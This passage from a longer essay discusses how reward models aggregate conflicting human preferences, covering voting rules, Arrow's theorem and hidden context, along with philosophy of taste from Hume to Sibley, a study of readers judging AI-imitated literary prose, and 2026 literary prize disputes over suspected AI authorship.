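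B is a defensible choice because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of readers rank A last. As Halpern and colleagues put it, the Borda count favours breadth of acceptability over depth of support. Critics usually complain that this gives bland work an advantage over distinctive work that some people love and others hate.

Developers may switch to a different rule without realising it. Many of them reduce each pair to its majority verdict before training, which seems like data cleaning. Halpern and colleagues point out that the scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks items by the number of majority contests they win. A wins both of its contests, so it comes first. *Differential Voting* (2026) reports that different loss functions also correspond to different voting rules and can't simply replace one another.

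The result also depends on which endings the judges see. If developers draw the endings for each comparison at random, B leads only when more than a fifth of the draws are C. In practice a language model writes the candidates, and it may write the same idea many times in slightly different words. If it often wrote dream endings, B would be more likely to beat A. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which raising a third response's share of the draws from 2% to 4% changes the winner. The paper also shows that direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model, has the same weakness even with unlimited data.

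One remedy is to give less weight to near-copies. This requires a measure of how similar two texts are, and a general measure may be misleading for fiction. For example, removing "still" from "The kettle was still warm" hardly changes the sentence, but some editors would say it changes the story's opening.

### Hidden context

The reward model got A and B wrong because its data didn't show which group each reader belonged to. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context. It includes anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity, the criterion they were applying or the day of the week.

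They proved that training with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks items by Borda count whenever there is hidden context. The proof assumes that every pair is equally likely to come up, that the data are unlimited, and that the model can give each item any score without affecting the others. Real reward models don't satisfy the last assumption, because they score every text with the same parameters, so correcting one score shifts others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model, which adds up weighted features of a text, can even rank two responses in the opposite order from every judge.

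Hidden context is harmless if it affects opinions of every piece independently and to the same extent, because the scores then rank the pieces by how much judges like them on average. A judge's passing moods might work like this, but the broken sentence doesn't, because it makes readers disagree about A far more than they disagree about B.

The more serious problem is that a slight preference and a strong one both count as one win. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, so training on users' choices removes the information. This saves the majority a little time, but a poorer student may never learn how to pay for college. The researchers proved that no method can always recover people's average satisfaction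 from comparisons that leave out hidden context, such as a user's family income, no matter how many comparisons there are.

In another example, Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups of readers who want summaries of different lengths.

| Readers | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Want short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefer medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
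| Average satisfaction | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average. But if each reader chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons and the others win slightly less than half, so medium summaries get the top score. Even with this tiny lead, reinforcement learning can make the model strongly favour medium summaries if it pushes the model hard enough towards the highest score.

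Judges who understand the Borda count can also exploit it. In the story example, the 60% who like A best could pretend to prefer C, the dream ending, to B. B's average would fall from 70% to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win with 60%.

### Arrow's theorem

Switching to another voting rule would not remove all of these difficulties. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof about procedures that turn individual rankings into a collective one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions that such a procedure might have to meet:

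- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone ranks X above Y, the collective ranking does too.
- There is nobody whose preferences always prevail.
- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks X against Y.

Arrow proved that no procedure can meet all five when there are more than two options. The theorem assumes a fixed, finite group of people and a procedure that uses only their rankings, not how strongly they feel.

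Majority voting fails the second condition. If three readers rank the endings ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. The Borda count always produces a ranking, but it fails the fifth condition, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose that the 40% of readers who ranked the endings B, C, A come to hate the dream ending and now rank them B, A, C. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B. But A's average rises to 80% while B's stays at 70%, so A overtakes B. (Dropping C altogether is a different kind of change, since Arrow's condition concerns different rankings of the same options.)

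Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that the fifth condition is too strict because it prevents a procedure from responding to the strength of people's preferences. He proposes a weaker version and shows that only the Borda count satisfies it along with several other standard conditions. The original example shows the appeal of this view. The 40% placed even the dream ending between B and A, which suggests that they greatly preferred B. The 60% placed nothing between A and B, so their preference may have been slight. But the 40% could show how much they disliked A only because the language model happened to write a dream ending.

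Marks out of ten avoid the theorem because they contain more information than a ranking, but they bring back the problem of harsh and generous judges. Another way to avoid it is to give up the single ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe a method called Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model against versions of itself. The goal is a model whose output judges would prefer at least half the time against any rival model's. If preferences formed a cycle, the model would vary its output among A, B and C. In the story example, though, A beats both rivals, so the model would always write A, and 40% of readers would always get the ending they like least.

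### Keeping the disagreement

A reward model can instead predict a range of verdicts, as Zhang and colleagues' model did. Siththaranjan and colleagues' version gives each piece an average score and a spread. They tested it on a dataset of chatbot conversations in which some judges had picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The model had no information about which criterion each judge had used. The text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when they trained the model on the helpfulness verdicts alone, 77% when they used the harmlessness verdicts alone, and 53% when they used both. The lower figure for the mixture suggests that something outside the text was affecting the choices.

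They also used the spread in a more cautious version of the method, which scored each response by the bottom of its range instead of the middle. This version preferred the harmful response for 13% of jailbreak prompts, down from 32%, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness stayed at 66%. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response for 25% of the prompts and was 68% accurate. The same caution would probably be a mistake in judging fiction, because a story that some readers love and others hate would score below one that nobody minds. The spread also doesn't show which readers hold which view.

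Developers who know which judge gave each verdict can model the judges separately and then choose a jury. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes an efficient way of doing this. The reward model learns a small set of scoring patterns and represents each judge as a weighted mixture of them. An explicit voting rule then combines the judges' predicted preferences. Developers could choose jurors who resemble the expected readers, or give experts more weight.

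Developers who use a jury still have to choose a voting rule. If six jurors rank the endings A, B, C and four rank them B, C, A, the jury picks A by majority and B by Borda count. But the developers have to choose the rule openly, instead of getting one by accident from the loss or the sampling. They also have to record who gave each verdict, collect enough verdicts from each judge, and defend their choice of jurors.

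A third approach makes the least satisfied group's satisfaction as high as possible. MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, is named after this idea. In the summary example, this approach selects medium, because every group then gets at least 1, while a short or long summary leaves at least one group with 0. The average is lower, however, at 1 instead of 1.33.

Shirali and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which is that comparisons reveal the gaps between a group's scores but not their level. Suppose we add 10 to every score for the readers who want long summaries and for those who slightly prefer medium. Their choices would stay the same, but the readers who want short summaries would now always be the worst off, so the rule would pick short. The comparisons can't show which scores are right. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under weak conditions, only weighted averages avoid this problem.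 The developers also have to decide what counts as a group, and a very small group with unusual tastes could determine the result for everyone.

A weaker form of protection rules out a choice only if another would make some group better off and no group worse off. Economists call the remaining choices Pareto-optimal, and *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) trains models to meet that standard. This standard is hard to object to, but it may not narrow the options much, and in the summary example it allows all three lengths.

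### One model per person

Developers can also predict what each person will like instead of looking for a common score. Training a separate model from scratch for everyone would take far too many verdicts, so most methods adjust one shared model for each person. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), for example, Poddar, Wan and colleagues infer a hidden variable that represents the user and make the reward model's scores depend on it.

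*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) tested personalised prediction on images. In its dataset, PAMELA, some 200 people gave about 70,000 ratings to 5,077 AI-generated images. About 15 people rated each image, using a slider from "bad" to "excellent". The researchers trained a model to predict a person's rating from the image, its prompt, the person's background and a learned profile of their taste. For a new person, the model uses their ratings of 15 images to find the five most similar people in its training data, then blends those five people's profiles.

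When predicting which of two images a new person had rated higher, the model was right 66.3% of the time. HPSv3, the best general reward model in the comparison, was right 64.3% of the time. The gain is small, and some of it may come from training on the same kind of images, which HPSv3 had not done.

Pairs on which two people disagreed are a better test. A single score for everyone must be wrong about one of the two people, so it can't be right more than 50% of the time. The personalised model was right 61.4% of the time for people in its training data and 55.2% for new people, so it had learned something about individual taste, but not much that helped with new people.

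Some of the remaining errors probably come from noise in the ratings. People rarely leave a slider in exactly the same place twice, so even a meaningless difference between two ratings counts as a preference. When Maerten and colleagues left out pairs with similar ratings, accuracy rose to nearly 80%.

They then used the model to improve images. A language model rewrote an image prompt 20 times, the personalised model scored the resulting images for a particular person, and the best prompt started the next round. Six people from the training data blindly compared images from 18 prompts. The researchers converted their choices into Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess.

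| Images | Score |
|---|---|
| Personalised for the viewer | 1065 |
| Personalised for someone else | 1038 |
| Original | 1016 |
| Optimised with HPSv3 | 959 |
| Optimised with Q-Align | 922 |

On the usual Elo scale, a viewer would prefer an image personalised for them to the original about 57% of the time, and to an image personalised for someone else about 54% of the time. Of the 49-point gain over the original, 22 points came from changes that also suited other people's tastes, and 27 from matching the viewer's own. These figures may not hold for the public, because there were only six viewers and the model already had data on all of them. Over-optimising for the two general reward models, HPSv3 and Q-Align, made the images worse.

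Personalisation requires more data, training and storage than a single score. Halpern and colleagues note that it may also narrow what people see and reinforce the views they already hold. And it doesn't help when many people have to share one piece of work, such as a magazine story printed with the same ending for every reader.

### When several answers are acceptable

Even a perfect model of one person's taste would lose information if it returned only that person's favourite answer. For example, a person might well accept either of two dates for Malaysia's independence, 1957, when Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

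*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a study with 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts on subjects such as language, religion and work. An AI model wrote the prompts based on topics from Malaysian online discussions, and AI models produced three responses to each. Three participants read each prompt and its responses, and marked every response as acceptable or not, with a short reason. They could accept any number of the three, including none.

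In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one response. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses each had support from a majority of the three participants. Keeping only the most popular response would discard the others. It would have chosen the response in third position outright for only 14 prompts, although that response had majority support for 73. A forced choice between two acceptable responses would have recorded one of them as the loser.

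Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would still have had at least two majority-supported responses. The 79% figure therefore shows that participants were easy to satisfy, but it doesn't show that they agreed about which responses were good. The contrast between positions is also unreliable, because an arbitrary rule picked the winner for the 44 prompts with a tie for first place.

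The participants' written reasons are better evidence that the discarded responses had merit. One prompt was about a village proverb that might have been an insult. All three participants accepted a response with practical advice, and two also accepted one that interpreted the proverb as a gentle invitation to take part in local culture. A reader could want either kind of help.

Chua and colleagues studied how to choose a single winner and did not train a reward model. A reward model would have given the second response a somewhat lower score instead of discarding it. The language model would have stopped producing that response only if later training pushed it hard enough towards the highest-scoring one.

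## Whose judgement should count

Developers who train a model on a jury's verdicts must choose the jurors. For the story openings, they could ask the two editors, a thousand subscribers, or anyone willing to read for a small fee. If these groups prefer different kinds of openings, the choice of jurors determines which kind the model learns to write. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether some people's taste deserves more weight than others', and experiments with machine-written fiction now show how much the answer can matter.

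### Hume's good judges

The Scottish philosopher David Hume began *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) with the case against any standard. An opinion can be wrong because it fails to match a fact, but a feeling of pleasure in a poem doesn't have to match anything, so a thousand readers can feel differently about the same poem without any of them being mistaken. On this view, if one editor enjoys the kettle and another doesn't, they have nothing to argue about.

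Hume thought that this view is plausible only when two works are nearly equal. Nobody takes a reader seriously who ranks John Ogilby, a minor poet of the seventeenth century, level with John Milton. Hume compared this to claiming that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. If some preferences are absurd, then tastes are not all equal, and he tried to work out what makes one person's better than another's. He named five qualities of a good critic:

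- Good sense, which lets a critic see how the parts of a work fit together and how well it achieves its purpose.
- Delicacy, the ability to notice small qualities even when stronger ones mask them.
- Practice in the particular art, including more than one reading of the work in question.
- Comparison with many other works, good and bad.
- Freedom from prejudice, which means setting aside any friendship or rivalry with the author and taking the point of view of the intended audience.

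Few people have all five. The joint verdict of those who do, Hume concluded, is the true standard of taste.

David Hume explained delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen tasted wine from a large cask. Both called it good, but one noticed a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everybody laughed at them. But when the drinkers emptied the cask, they found an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

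Each kinsman noticed only one of the two flavours, so their accounts of the wine differed, but both were right. Together, the accounts described the wine fully, which is a good reason to want a joint verdict. Recording only the men's verdicts would have lost these details, since both said that the wine was good.

Developers could test judges of writing in the same way, by planting a flaw in a story, such as a character whose eyes change colour between scenes, and seeing who notices. But the key proved only that the wine tasted of leather and iron, not that leather makes wine worse, and some drinkers might like it. Hume thought that general principles serve as the key in criticism. You show the bad critic a principle in books where they already feel its effect, then show that it also applies to the disputed book. This works only if the critic accepts the principle. An editor who thinks a first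 line should make readers curious won't fault the line about the kettle for doing so.

Hume's advice to read a work more than once may help the editors more. He observed that florid, superficial beauty pleases at first but soon grows dull. The editor who likes the kettle should therefore tire of it after several readings if it is a gimmick. If the line still works on the tenth reading, it is harder to call the kettle a gimmick.

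### Are good judges just people who like good books?

Hume himself asked where we can find such critics and how we can tell them from pretenders, which is the main objection to his answer. If we define good books as the ones good critics like, and good critics as the ones who like good books, our definitions are circular and explain neither.

Hume's first reply was that a critic's qualities are matters of fact, which people can investigate like any other. This is partly right, since we can find out how many novels a critic has read, plant flaws in a text to test delicacy, and hide authors' names to reduce prejudice. Good sense is harder to check, because people who disagree about a story often disagree about who has understood it. He also needed to show that a critic with these qualities should outrank one without them. He said that everyone agrees such a person is preferable, but a reader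 who loves thrillers could admire a critic's learning and still not want the critic to choose their books.

Hume's second reply is known as the test of time. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he still pleased them in Paris and London, despite every change of government, religion and language. Fashion or authority can make a bad poet popular for a while, but fashions differ from place to place and don't last. So we can recognise the merit of some works without first choosing the critics. We can then test critics on those works and trust the ones who judge them well to judge new books.

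Like averaging, the argument fails if different periods and countries share an error. Schools and libraries pass the same books from one generation to the next, and empires have carried them abroad. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that what a society calls good taste is the taste of its dominant class. If that class both selects the classics and trains the critics, admiring the classics shows only that a critic has absorbed that training.

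Some of Hume's own rankings have lasted better than others. He thought it as absurd to call John Bunyan the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison as to call Ogilby the equal of Milton, yet Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* is now far better known than anything Addison wrote. This is a reason to wait and see which works last rather than rely on a well-qualified critic in the meantime, but neither a magazine editor choosing the next story nor an AI developer can wait that long.

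Scholars disagree about which of these tests Hume regarded as the standard. Friday (1998), in *Hume's Sceptical Standard of Taste*, finds hints of at least four candidates in the essay: a set of rules, a decision between conflicting feelings, an ideal spectator, and the test of time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics* attributes some of the conflicting readings to Hume's archaic vocabulary. The candidates would lead to different training data, because developers could use a set of rules as a rubric but would have reason to recruit experts if the standard were an ideal spectator.

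### Differences that are nobody's fault

Hume allowed that even good critics may disagree because of their temperaments or the customs of their own time and country, and that no standard can settle these disagreements. A reader might prefer the love poet Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and the historian Tacitus at fifty. Some readers like concise prose while others like ornament, and some will forgive twenty faults for one superb passage while others can't. Critics can have a favourite style, but they are mistaken if they condemn all the others.

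By this account, the two editors may both be good judges, but one values curiosity and the other restraint, so there is no joint verdict for them to reach. Hume's standard places Milton above Ogilby and disqualifies careless or biased readers, but it doesn't rank two good works that suit different temperaments. TASTE takes a similar approach, keeping only the pairs that a confident researcher had scored far apart.

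Hume did not extend this tolerance to morals. He considered it a real defect for a poem to present cruelty without disapproval, whatever the customs of the poet's age. He also showed his own prejudices in the same essay, calling the Quran a "wild and absurd performance" and assuming that "a peasant or Indian" would admire the crudest painting. A critic can sincerely recommend freedom from prejudice and still be prejudiced, which is one more reason to want a panel of judges whose prejudices differ.

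### Kant and the relativists

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant agreed with Hume that nobody can prove a poem beautiful, but in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790) he denied that calling it beautiful just reports the speaker's pleasure. If you say that a wine is pleasant, you will accept the correction that it is pleasant to you, but if you say that a poem is beautiful, you are claiming that everyone ought to agree, and you think that anyone who doesn't is missing something. You can claim this while knowing that many people won't agree, because you aren't predicting that they will.

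Kant thought we are entitled to make this claim because of where the pleasure comes from. When we find something beautiful, imagination and understanding work together freely, without applying a rule. Everyone has these faculties, so if my pleasure doesn't depend on anything peculiar to me, such as wanting to own the painting, everyone should be able to share it. The weak step is from shared faculties to shared pleasure, because two people may have the same faculties and still respond differently to the same poem. Neither can be certain that their response is free of private interest.

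Kant gave expert opinion less authority than Hume did. He described a young poet who is convinced that his poem is beautiful. Neither the public nor his friends can persuade him otherwise, and he would be wrong to give in just because they outnumber him. Later, when practice has sharpened his judgement, he changes his mind of his own accord. Other people's verdicts can prompt him to look again, but he has to judge for himself. A reward model is trained only on other people's verdicts, so on Kant's view it predicts judgements of taste without making any, because making one requires feeling pleasure oneself.

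Relativists return to the view that Hume started from, often in a more careful form. They can say that a work is good or bad only relative to a standard, such as that of a literary magazine or of people who read thrillers on trains. Judges can still make mistakes in applying a standard, so relativists need not say that every opinion is as good as every other. This view fits the editors well, since they remain divided even though each can follow the other's reasoning and could correct a colleague who had misread the line.

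One difficulty for relativism is that the editors seem to contradict each other. If one means "good by the standard of curiosity" and the other means "not good by the standard of restraint", both can be right and they aren't really disagreeing. Another difficulty is that people try to improve their taste. A reader who outgrows a favourite novel usually feels that they now see its faults, not just that their taste has changed. A relativist can reply that the reader is judging the old taste by the new one, and would have condemned the new taste just as confidently ten years earlier.

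Under relativism, someone assembling a jury asks who the work is for instead of who is right. That question is easier to answer for a magazine, which knows its subscribers, than for a general chatbot.

### Trained readers against general readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared the judgements of readers with long practice in literature with those of readers without it. They hid the authorship of every text.

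The practised readers were 28 people from leading American postgraduate programmes in creative writing. The others were 516 college-educated people from Britain and the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The 28 also wrote the human texts, for $75 each. Each text was up to 450 words long and imitated the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The writers worked from 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the excerpt's events, with no time limit.

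The researchers gave the same instructions to three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Three people wrote an excerpt for each author, and the researchers paired each of these 150 human excerpts with an AI excerpt in the same author's style. Three trained readers and 19 general readers judged each pair, and nobody judged their own work. The readers chose the better-written excerpt and, separately, the one closer to the author's style, and explained each choice in two or three sentences.

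In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into short passages, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage. They then trained a copy of the model to produce the passage from the description. The model learned by imitation and was not rewarded for pleasing readers. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with the three human excerpts for that author. This time, 21 general readers and three trained readers judged each pair.

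The paper reports the results as odds ratios, which can make a preference look stronger than it is. Suppose readers choose the AI excerpt 70% of the time. The AI's odds of winning are 70 to 30, or 2.33, and the human's are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 5.4. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and anything below 1 favours the human. The table's shares for prompted text follow from the odds ratios in the same way.

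| Readers | AI text | Odds ratio for quality | AI chosen | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Prompted only | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| General | Prompted only | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Trained | Fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| General | Fine-tuned | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

When the AI was only prompted, trained readers judged the human excerpt better nearly three times as often as the AI's, while general readers leaned towards the AI's. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's text, though the trained readers' preference was slight, with a margin of error running from about 52% to 63%. Their preference on style was much stronger. They chose the fine-tuned text 74% of the time, and general readers chose it 80% of the time.

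If a developer had counted every reader's vote on the prompted excerpts equally, the AI would have won about 53% of the votes. The 19 general readers of each pair would have outvoted the three trained ones, and a reward model trained on those votes would have learned to prefer the text that the trained readers disliked. The developer might never have noticed, because 53% suggests that readers had little preference either way.

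### What the trained readers had in common

The kappas seem to favour Hume. Trained readers agreed with one another far more than general readers did, as one would expect if practice helps people see what is in a text. As a group, the trained readers were almost evenly split between human and AI excerpts, yet their kappa was 0.67, which means that two of them picked the same excerpt about 84% of the time. So they largely agreed about which excerpts were good, and these were sometimes human and sometimes AI. General readers agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance. Their preference for AI text is real, but it shows up only when averaged over many readers.

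But agreement can also come from a shared education. The 28 readers came from a small number of programmes, which may teach a common style as well as sharper reading. They were also judging one another's work, as colleagues of one set of authors and potential competitors of the other. Hume warned against judging as a friend or rival of the author.

Hiding the authorship removes this problem only if readers can't guess who or what wrote the text. The prompted excerpts had recognisable features, including a high density of clichés, and Pangram, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be machine-written, identified 97% of them. The higher Pangram's score for a prompted excerpt, the less the trained readers liked it, but general readers showed no such aversion. The trained readers may have disliked the clichés because they had seen them too often, or they may have recognised machine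 writing and marked it down. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimated that clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between Pangram's scores and trained readers' choices, which leaves most of it unexplained.

The fine-tuned excerpts don't show which of these explanations is right. Fine-tuning removed most of both the clichés and the signs of machine writing, and Pangram flagged only 3% of the results. Readers would have become more favourable whether they hated clichés or machine writing.

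A further experiment could test Hume's account more directly. If general readers enjoy the prompted style because it is new to them, they should tire of it after reading a few hundred examples, and their choices should move towards those of the trained readers. If their choices stayed the same, that would support the relativist's explanation that the two groups want different things from prose.

### What 450 words can't show

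Readers can judge a writer's control of sentences and voice from a 450-word excerpt, but not whether a plot holds together, a character changes believably, or an ending justifies the beginning. Hume assigned these qualities to good sense. Readers also can't tell from a single reading of a short passage whether its charm will last.

The task also left out a large part of writing, because the outline supplied the subject and settled what should happen. The human writers were imitating someone else, which may not be what they do best, and they worked from 20 sample passages, while each fine-tuned model had trained on an author's complete works. A model can outdo talented writers at this exercise, but the study didn't test how it would compare with the same writers working on their own stories in their own styles.

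All three models date from 2024, which is old for this field, so the trained readers' strong preference for human writing over prompted text may not hold for newer models. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-4o, so comparing the second experiment with the first means comparing one model with an average of three. The second experiment also used only 30 AI excerpts.

More recent evidence from general readers is consistent with the original study. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind quiz that *The New York Times* ran in March 2026, in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI's. People chose to take the quiz, so they may not represent readers in general, and the quiz did not separate practised readers from the rest. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite reporting in *The New Yorker* that even accomplished novelists struggled to tell imitations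 by fine-tuned models from human writing.

### Prizewinning stories under suspicion

All of these readers judged without being told who the author was. In 2026, disputes over two literary prizes showed what can happen when readers suspect they know.

"The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, won the Caribbean section of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The competition had 7,806 entries, and Farook (2026) explains in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that the judges read them without knowing who wrote them. The regional judge called the story's language "sublime" and "precise yet richly evocative" (Commonwealth Foundation, *Revisit the 2026 prize*). After the literary magazine *Granta* published the story in May, some readers alleged that AI had written it. The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize* contrasts the judge's praise with complaints about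 the story's "syntactical tics".

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, investigated for a month and concluded that AI was not used to write any of the winning stories. It interviewed all the regional winners about how they worked and examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents (Farook, 2026, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*). On 30 June the story won the overall prize, and the chair of the judges called it "original, poetic and deeply moving".

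The Caine Prize for African Writing had a similar dispute in October. The prize's *2026 Winner* describes "The Blue Fighter", by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, as a "powerful story" of fatherhood, ambition and financial hardship. allAfrica's *Caine Prize Launches Investigation Into AI Allegations Against Zimbabwean Winner Kundizeza* (2026) reports that a critic in *The Atlantic* called it "maudlin and full of tired tropes" and suggested that AI might have written it. The prize's review found no evidence of generative AI, and the award stands. According to the prize's *Press* page, an independent forensic investigator analysed the data stored with the author's four drafts, which represented up to 27 hours of work, and the author and publisher documented how the story had developed.

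These disputes are not experiments. The stories' critics were mostly not the people who had praised them, and competent readers often disagree about a story even when they don't suspect that a machine wrote it. It is also unclear whether readers suspected a machine because the prose seemed poor, or found the prose poor because they suspected a machine.

One line from Nazir's story shows how suspicion that a machine wrote it could change a reader's verdict: "She had the kind of walking that made benches become men." Dancey-Downs, in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, calls it confusing. A reader who trusts the author will look for a meaning, and may find that men sitting as still as the benches come to life as she passes. A reader who expects a machine has no reason to look, because the line already seems to be a machine's error.

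Experiments that change only the label on a work give better evidence. In a 2023 study by Horton, White and Iyengar, people valued the same art less when it was labelled as AI-made. Li and colleagues found in 2024 that disclosing AI help lowered readers' average ratings of essays and stories, and often made the ratings vary more between readers.

### Should authorship matter?

Hume would say that a critic should consider nothing but the work. On that view, a reader who marks down a story after learning its origin makes the same mistake as one who marks it down because a rival wrote it.

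But some readers value a story partly as one person's account of life to another. Nazir has said that his story grew from what he saw as a child, walking to school past rum shops, and Kundizeza has said that his drew on his own experiences. If a reader cares about that connection, learning that it doesn't exist changes what the work is, much as learning that a memoir is invented does. The reader may still admire the sentences. It would help to ask readers separately how good the text is and how much they value that a particular person wrote it, since a single verdict mixes the two.

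These questions are easier to separate when a prize allows AI. Yu reports in *Award-Winning AI Literature* that Japan's Hoshi award received 2,107 entries in 2026, and that the organisers counted 491 of them as partly AI-created. Three of the four winners in its general division had used AI at some stage, though one had apparently used it only to name a fictional disease.

Where AI is forbidden, some writers may be suspected of using it more readily than others. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) notes that the writers accused in the year's prize disputes were all non-white. Ellah Wakatama, chair of the Caine Prize, called this racism. *The Atlantic* told NPR that it did not take such a suggestion lightly and that raising the possibility was in the public interest. Hume's warning about critics who make no allowance for another nation's readers applies here,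 since an idiom can look like a mistake to someone who has never heard it.

The suspicion also spread to older stories. Some commentators said that the Commonwealth prize rewarded a postcolonial formula that a machine could easily copy. In *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, Kejera (2026), whose own story was shortlisted in 2020, reread every winner since 2012 to check. The stories shared some features, such as little plot and much reflection, but Kejera found them too varied and experimental to call formulaic. As a former finalist, Kejera has an interest in that conclusion, though few of the accusers have probably read as many of the stories.

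Kejera also noticed that most of the stories reach their main point within two paragraphs. Kejera suggested that this is because the first readers for prizes and magazines are often volunteers with hundreds of stories to read, who favour ones they can grasp quickly. A story that mentions a warm kettle in its first line, for example, may appeal more to a tired reader than to a rested one, so even a well-qualified judge's taste can reflect working conditions.

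Detection programs can't establish who wrote a story. The Caine Prize concluded that they are not reliable enough to determine authorship on their own, and the Commonwealth Foundation declined to use them, partly because entrants had not agreed to have unpublished work uploaded. NPR reports that a 2023 study found many detectors biased against non-native writers of English, while most studies of Pangram, a newer detector, have found no such errors. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, where the researchers knew who had written what, Pangram never mistook a human excerpt for a machine's, but it missed nearly all the excerpts from fine-tuned models. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote something. The human excerpts came from 28 writers living in the United States, so the results are also weak evidence of how Pangram would classify fiction from Harare or rural Trinidad.

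The Caine Prize will ask for declarations about AI from 2027 and give its judges guidance on raising concerns. Developers who collect preferences rarely have such declarations or a record of judges' concerns, so a judge's suspicions about AI use may influence a preference pair without the developers knowing.

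## Whether standards of quality can be written down

Developers who have chosen their judges can ask them for rules as well as verdicts. The editor who prefers the stairs might write, "Don't open with a puzzle. Name one ordinary thing and don't explain why it matters." An AI judge could apply these rules to a million openings, and other editors could read the rules and object to them. But the opening "There was still a doormat" follows both rules, and the editor might well find it flat. This could mean that the rules need improving or that no set of rules would ever be enough.

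### Sibley's argument

The British philosopher Frank Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, argued that no set would be enough. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can tell that a novel has many characters or that a painting is mostly pale blue. Seeing that the novel is tightly knit or that the painting is serene also takes taste, by which Sibley meant an ability to notice things rather than a set of likings. He called words such as "graceful", "unified" and "moving" aesthetic terms, and argued roughly as follows:

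1. Aesthetic qualities depend on ordinary features. If a vase is delicate, something about its colour, thickness or curves makes it so.
2. No fixed set of features defines an aesthetic term. Every square has four equal sides and four right angles, but different things are graceful for different reasons.
3. Ordinary features don't add up to an aesthetic quality either, as they do with looser words such as "intelligent". Playing chess well can only count in favour of someone's intelligence, and if the person also learns quickly and weighs evidence well, at some point nobody can deny that they are intelligent. No description of an unseen vase, however full, forces us to admit that it is delicate.
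4. So people apply aesthetic terms by perceiving the quality, not by following rules.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Sibley supported it by pointing out that pale, slim, light things are often delicate but also often insipid. A regular metre can make one poem powerful and another monotonous. Ruling out everything that usually spoils the effect doesn't help either. In law, an offer and an acceptance make a contract unless there is fraud, duress or something similar, but a vase with no angles and no bright colours can still fail to be graceful.

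Sibley did accept rules that exclude a quality. For example, a painting that consists of a few bars of pale blue and grey can't be garish. He also admitted some exceptions to his main claim, though he considered them marginal. Thinner glass is usually more delicate, and a sufficiently gruesome description of a face may show that the face is ugly.

If rules can't settle the matter, critics need another way to persuade people. Sibley listed several ways they try to get others to see what they see: pointing at a detail, offering a metaphor, comparing the work with another, repeating themselves, or waving an arm. When the editor calls the kettle a gimmick, the colleague may reread the line and notice something contrived. A capable judge can use a written criterion in the same way, as a guide to where to look.

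### Objections to Sibley

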